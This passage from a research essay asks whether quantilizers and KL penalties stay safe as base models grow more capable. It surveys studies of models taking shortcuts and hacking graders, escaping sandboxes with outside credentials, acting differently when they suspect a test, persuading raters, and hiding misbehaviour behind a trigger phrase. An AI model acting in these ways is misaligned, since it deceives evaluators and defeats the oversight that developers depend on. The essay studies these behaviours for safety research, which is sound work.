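The clearest evidence on whether inclination offsets competence comes from science problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replaced the required reasoning with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers until one fit. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the team used these labels to build a panel of AI judges, which then checked 3,528 solutions to contest and research-level problems. The judges did not see whether the final answers were correct, so the results include failed shortcuts, which ImpossibleBench leaves out.

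The published rates are enough to calculate how often each model's shortcuts succeeded. The table lists six of the eleven models, from least to most accurate.

| Model | Answers that used a shortcut | Shortcuts that got the right answer | Successful shortcuts among all answers | Honest correct answers | Shortcuts among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 44% |
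| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 9% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 43% | 8.9% | 33.1% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 26% | 3.6% | 40.4% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 42% | 5.2% | 41.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 46% | 10.1% | 38.0% | 21% |

Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, the inclination to take shortcuts fell by a factor of 2.7, but the success rate of shortcuts rose by a factor of 6.3, so successful shortcuts became 2.3 times as common. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, inclination fell just enough to offset the higher success rate. Whether more capable models cheat more or less therefore varies from model to model, even on the same problems.

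The last column is more reassuring. Honest success grew faster than successful shortcuts, so shortcuts made up a smaller share of correct answers in every stronger model. A quantilizer that selects only correct answers would pick a shortcut about 44 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 as its base, and about 21 percent of the time with GPT-5.5. This supports the honest-route explanation when all correct answers get the same score. But if a model can solve a problem only by a shortcut, every selected answer would be a shortcut, and GPT-5.5 would find one more often.

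Ren and colleagues also found that when models failed to solve a problem properly, the weaker ones were more likely to take a shortcut. GPT-4.1 did so 64 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a stronger model isn't necessarily more inclined to cheat on tasks it can't solve honestly. It can still be more dangerous, because its attempts to cheat, though fewer, succeed more often.

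These shortcuts are harmless compared with deception. The judges missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that experts confirmed, and the success rates partly reflect which problems each model took shortcuts on. Newer models did not always take fewer shortcuts. On a smaller set of problems, the share of shortcuts fell across three versions of GPT and three of Gemini. It fell from 50 to 20 percent between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose to 35 percent in Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate. Gui found essentially no cheating by Opus 4.8 on software repairs.

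### Persuasion and sandbox escapes

More serious deception would require other skills, such as persuasion. When people score a model's work, persuading them can raise the proxy reward without improving the work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent AI models with people in nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about policy. The AI models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

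Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies found early AI systems no more persuasive than people on average, so AI's ability to persuade has grown. Much of its advantage seems to come from speed and volume. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A developer could therefore reduce this advantage by limiting what the model may show to human raters. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments do not measure whether it would try to mislead a rater without being told to.

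The strongest evidence that models are becoming less inclined to cheat comes from Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Most could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

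Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the outside evaluator METR, which called an early version a substantial step above Fable 5.1, a sibling of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. The post also notes that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities. Yet the rate of cheating on tasks where only cheating could succeed fell about thirteenfold, so greater capability does not have to bring more cheating even on such tasks.

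But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If the model never broke out when it suspected a test, and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test in about 92 percent of scenarios, a high but possible share, to produce the observed rate.

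Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing accounted for some but not all of the improvement in the behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal signals associated with artificial situations. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The Sonnet 4.5 result cannot establish how much awareness contributed to the thirteenfold fall in Mythos.

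Models' inclination to misbehave also does not fall evenly across kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, although it broke out of the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5. The company had earlier called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's safety report, explains that the rare misaligned actions of a more capable model can do more harm. Expected damage can therefore rise even as harmful acts become rarer, if each one does more harm.

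### Finished models and base distributions

These results are hard to apply to quantilizers and KL anchoring, mainly because almost all of them come from models that were trained further after pretraining. If the base is a pretrained model, the cheating rate of a finished model built on it does not measure the base's harmful mass. Mythos 5.2 may have escaped less often because Anthropic changed its later training, while the pretrained model's own tendency to attempt escapes could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

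Training after pretraining can greatly affect how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, on a test of reward hacking with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This 23-fold difference is larger than the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. The survey therefore does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models. Gui likewise attributes the search for leaked solutions to reinforcement learning in environments that contained such leaks, rather than to greater intelligence.

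Later training may also hide a model's ability to cheat instead of removing it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked how well models learned to predict what a flawed evaluator would accept. A model with 1.5 billion parameters barely learned this and hacked only 8 percent of the time by the end of training. In other models, instruction tuning seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety behaviour partly kept the models from using it to hack. Such a model could have a low cheating rate and still be able to cheat, and an optimizer that rewarded cheating might undo the restraint.

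The rates are more directly relevant when developers use a finished model as the anchor, as some do, because the base distribution then includes the model's inclination to cheat after later training. But the benchmarks often let an agent try several times and use feedback from failed tests, so their rates are not the probability of cheating in a single draw. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions raised average cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. To estimate the harmful mass for a quantilizer, a developer would have to sample from the actual anchor with the prompts it will receive.

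## Changing the anchor or the budget as models improve

A developer who samples from a new pretrained model may find a higher harmful mass than in the old one. The developer can still use the new model, but may have to allow less optimization, anchor to something weaker, anchor only part of the model's behaviour, or make the reward more cautious. Each change targets a different premise of the argument about competent harm, and each has a drawback.

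### Tightening the budget

A smaller budget counters the premise that harmful plans the base already produces fit within it. Since a quantilizer's cost ceiling is 1/q times the base's expected cost, keeping the ceiling constant when the base changes means raising q in proportion:

new q = old q × (new base's expected cost / old base's expected cost).

In the worked example, the harmful mass rises sixtyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.006, so q has to rise from 1 to 60 percent to keep the same ceiling on harm. The quantilizer's maximum divergence from its base, ln(1/q), falls from 4.6 to 0.5 nats. It now discards only the worst-scoring 40 percent of draws. If scores follow a normal curve, its average score is about 0.6 standard deviations above the base's average, compared with 2.7 before. If the harmful mass had risen more than a hundredfold, no value of q would keep the old ceiling, because plain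 imitation of the base would already exceed it.

The other methods have to be tightened at least as much. The table gives the loosest settings that keep successful deceptions to 1 percent of outputs. The row for the KL penalty again assumes that all outputs except successful deceptions earn the same reward.

| Method | Weak base | Strong base |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 1% | q = 60% |
| Best-of-N | N = 100 | N = 1 |
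| KL penalty: factor by which training may multiply the odds of deception | 101 | 1.7 |
| KL cap, worst case | 0.036 nats | 0.001 nats |

For the KL penalty, this means raising β about ninefold.

The new model's skill at writing sound programs does not fully make up for the loss. If half of its draws are sound, then at q = 60 percent about 83 percent of the selected programs are sound, 1 percent are deceptive and the rest fail the tests. The weak model at q = 1 percent gave 99 percent sound programs at the same risk, so the developer would do better to keep it. But the two models are about equally useful if the developer accepts the slightly higher risk of running the new model at q = 50 percent.

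Developers will also feel pressure in the other direction. In a forum discussion of a design similar to a quantilizer, one commenter pointed out that a little more optimization is always tempting, that each step adds little damage, and that people may notice the dangerous threshold only after crossing it. Someone replied that people may be less tempted to raise a budget that comes from theory than one they set by hand. The rule for rescaling q provides such a budget, but it requires the developer to know the harmful mass.

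### Measuring the harmful mass

An error in the estimate changes the ceiling by the same factor. If the developer underestimates the harmful mass tenfold and sets q accordingly, the true ceiling is ten times higher than the developer intended.

Plain sampling works only for fairly common harms. If n draws contain no harm, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. The developer would have to check about 30,000 draws and find no harm in any of them to confirm that a 0.01-quantilizer does harm at most 1 percent of the time, and about 300 million to confirm a limit of one in a million.

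Importance sampling needs far fewer draws. The developer samples from an altered distribution A that produces the harm often, then corrects for the alteration:

harmful mass = average of B(x)/A(x) over samples from A, counting harmless samples as zero.

If half the samples from A are harmful and each is 5,000 times as likely under A as under the base B, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built A by steering, which meant adding a direction that separates harmful examples from harmless ones to the model's internal activations. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000. They also found that the most likely answer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model, was harmful for only 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests, but 10,000 samples per request produced at least one harmful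 answer for 74 percent of them.

The rates depended heavily on wording. Rephrasing one request, without trying to trick the model, raised the estimated rate for the open model Phi-4 from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A value of q that suits one prompt may therefore be far too low for another with the same meaning.

The method works only if the steered model produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If steering brings out crude harm while the original's rare harm is subtle, the samples may miss it, making the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues concede that a strong misaligned system could also evade the AI judge that identifies harm. They tested safety-trained chat models on single questions, not pretrained models or agents.

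Harm may also depend on a rare prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random prompt makes a model choose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. They knew the right answers from about 4.3 billion random prompts. Their importance samplers search for prompts that trigger the token, and one of them draws prompts in proportion to

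(ordinary probability of the prompt) × exp(model's score for the token / T),

where T is a constant. This has the same form as the optimum of KL-anchored training, with T in place of β. The search that a developer wants to limit can therefore also help to measure the danger.

If such a search finds no triggering prompt, it estimates the risk as zero, even when the risk is real. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find one. It splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, turning 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. All the models had one to four layers, and the prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens. Wu and Hilton call single-token behaviour unrealistic because the behaviours people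 worry about involve long texts or plans carried out in the world.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to this setting and found that the importance samplers often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, was less biased. But when they penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, the recombination method could score better. A developer choosing q has the same reason to penalize underestimates more, since an overestimate only wastes performance. Their models were also small transformers.

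Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst prompts in a test to the worst prompts in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores

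ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Along that line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has ln p = −12, or about 6 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has ln p = −9, or about 1 in 8,000. The factor is 3/4, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 is −6.75, or about 1 in 850.

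Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested two of Anthropic's pretrained base models, among others, so this evidence is unusually relevant to anchors. However, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence and so missed other ways of saying the same thing. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that the prompts in deployment would be of the same kinds as those in the test. The fitted line no longer holds for a new base model, so the developer has to measure again.

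Only *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) included recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the samples reach the target after three rounds, the estimated probability of reaching the target is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, but the behaviour tested in these two models was excessively long output. Length increases gradually, so each round can select prompts that produce longer output, whereas a deception that either works or fails may have no intermediate results to select. The prompts also came from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

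All these methods need some way to recognize harm. Successful deceptions pass the automatic tests, so counting them requires a better check than the reward provides. A developer could add that check to the reward if it were practical to run throughout training, so measuring the harmful mass is most useful when it isn't, as with a human audit of a few hundred programs. None of the five studies used its estimates to set a budget or tracked the harmful mass across successively stronger base models.

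### A weaker or simpler anchor

A developer can also anchor to a less capable model, so that the anchor need not contain more skilled harm as models improve. In a forum discussion of quantilizing from human behaviour, one participant thought quantilization was safe when the result is a slightly "lucky" imitation of a human. The same would hold for a slightly lucky version of some simpler base distribution, but the result would not be as smart. The participant warned that optimizing harder produces an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like actions to serve its own purposes, and that this might not take much more optimization if the agent quantilizes one step at a time.

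A quantilizer draws every output from its anchor, so a developer who uses a weaker model as the anchor gives up the new model. With KL anchoring, the developer can still train the new model while penalizing its divergence from the weaker one.

In the worked example, the weak base writes sound programs in 2 percent of its draws. By the grouping formula, a policy that writes them 99 percent of the time is at least 3.8 nats from the weak base but can be as close as 0.6 nats to the strong one. Constant deception is 9.2 nats from the weak base and 5.1 from the strong one. Switching to the weak anchor therefore puts deception 4.1 nats further away and honest work 3.2 nats further away, a net advantage of only 0.9 nats. A weaker anchor helps only to the extent that skill at harm has grown faster than skill at honest work.

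Harmless differences between the strong model's usual prose and the weak model's also use up the budget.

The loss may be tolerable for some work. Another participant in the forum discussion noted that a system quantilizing from human behaviour might be only modestly better than a person but far faster. An older anchor may also make the system less likely to hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if its base distribution made it very unlikely. People now delegate work to AI agents every day, so a model trained on recent text probably assigns delegation a much higher probability than an older model would.

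Developers could also change the anchor without weakening it, such as by using the pessimistic imitator or by pretraining on text about aligned AIs, which lowers the model's inclination to cause harm rather than its competence. The forum participants offered their judgment of weaker anchors but no experimental evidence. To test that judgment properly, researchers would need to train one strong model toward reference models of several strengths, then compare the harm at equal usefulness.

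### Anchoring only the default behaviour

A limit on everything the model writes restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. Taylor's original paper suggested a narrower limit. MIRI describes "targeted-impact" quantilization as requiring low impact within a restricted domain but not overall. The aim is to gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

In October 2026, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried a narrower KL penalty. They propose that a chat model has a default persona, the character it shows without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under other instructions as well. Their persona-preserving regularization trains the model for reward under one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each request) but measures divergence from the initial model under the default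 prompt:

training loss under the task prompt + w · KL(trained model ‖ initial model) under the default prompt.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A flaw in the grader made it accept any answer that defined its own testing function, as long as the function ran without an error, and an empty test received the same reward as a correct program. The table shows accuracy under the training prompt and the range of hacking rates under four prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

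| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reward only | 45.4% | 42–55% |
| Reward with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| Reward with persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | at most 0.2% |

Raising the ordinary penalty's weight to 0.05 also stopped the hacking, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that it did so largely by preventing useful change. Accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt. The new method seems to keep most of the gain, although the 3.5-point gap between the two penalties is no larger than the variation between runs. Its effect on hacking is much clearer, since even with w at 0.01, a fifth of the main setting, hacking stayed at or below 0.7 percent except under a prompt that explained the exploit and allowed it.

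Surprisingly, the penalty prevented hacking under the training prompt, where nothing measured divergence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made hacks rarer everywhere, so training seldom sampled a hack to reinforce. Their supervised experiments fit this explanation. When the training examples demonstrated hacking, Qwen3-4B still hacked 74 percent of the time under the training prompt, but only 11 percent under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 87 and 25 percent.

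The method therefore addresses the premise that the optimizer keeps and strengthens successful hacks, by making the optimizer less likely to find any. A stronger base model could weaken this protection by starting with a higher hack rate. Each run sampled about 51,000 answers. At a constant rate of one hack in 10,000, a run would contain about five hacks, compared with about 300 at the worked example's rate of 0.6 percent. Qwen3-4B's measured starting rate was zero.

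Narrowing the anchor also removes the guarantee that comes from limiting all outputs. Zhao and colleagues in effect demonstrated this by training Llama-3.1-8B to misbehave only when a trigger phrase was present. When the penalty was applied, the model gave misaligned answers 60 to 69 percent of the time with the trigger and less than 5 percent of the time without it, so a developer who tested it only without the trigger would have seen a fairly safe model.

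Zhao and colleagues did not test how the method performs as the base model grows. Their reinforcement learning experiment used one model with 4 billion parameters, and they used the Llama model only for supervised training.

### Moving the caution into the reward

The argument about competent harm also assumes that harmful plans score well. A reward model that gives low scores to outputs it has little evidence about would weaken that premise directly. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one in two steps. They first fit an ordinary reward model to human preferences. They then adjust it to minimize

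(average score of its own best-of-N outputs − average score of a reference policy's outputs) + β · (error on the human preferences).

Here β is the weight on fitting the preferences, not a KL coefficient. The first part lowers the scores of whatever the reward model currently scores highest, and the second prevents the first from lowering scores that the human data support. Best-of-N makes the procedure simple because no other way of choosing among the same N samples can get a higher score from the current reward model, so each update uses the strongest adversary of that kind without having to train one.

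Xu and colleagues used Pythia models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger AI model compared them with human-written summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

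On summaries, training without a KL penalty collapsed with the ordinary reward but gave the best result in the table with the pessimistic reward. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward makes the penalty unnecessary and that the penalty excludes some good policies. The experiment supports this for their setting. But the best result is only 0.6 percentage points better than the ordinary method with a penalty, so the pessimistic reward replaced the anchor without clearly improving on it. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic reward did clearly better, scoring 98.3 against 91.8.

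The theory behind the method doesn't cover policies as far from the base model as the one trained in the experiment. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough preference data, best-of-N on the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as best-of-N on any other reward in the class considered, provided that the data cover the rival policy and the class contains the true reward. Their bound on the shortfall also grows with (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. This factor is about 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. Best-of-64, the opponent they used before the unpenalized training, stays within about 3.2 nats of the base model, while the trained policy reached a divergence of 114.

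A stronger base could make this training more effective. The chance that a set of 64 draws contains at least one successful deception is about 0.6 percent with the weak base from the worked example and about 32 percent with the strong one. Training would therefore expose the reward model to more deceptions and provide more chances to lower their scores. But if the deceptions also fooled the people who supplied the preferences, the second part of the objective would keep the deceptions' scores high.

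Xu and colleagues did not vary the size of the policy or the reward model. A test with stronger models would also need preference data that include convincing deceptions, since raters get little practice at spotting them from poor summaries.
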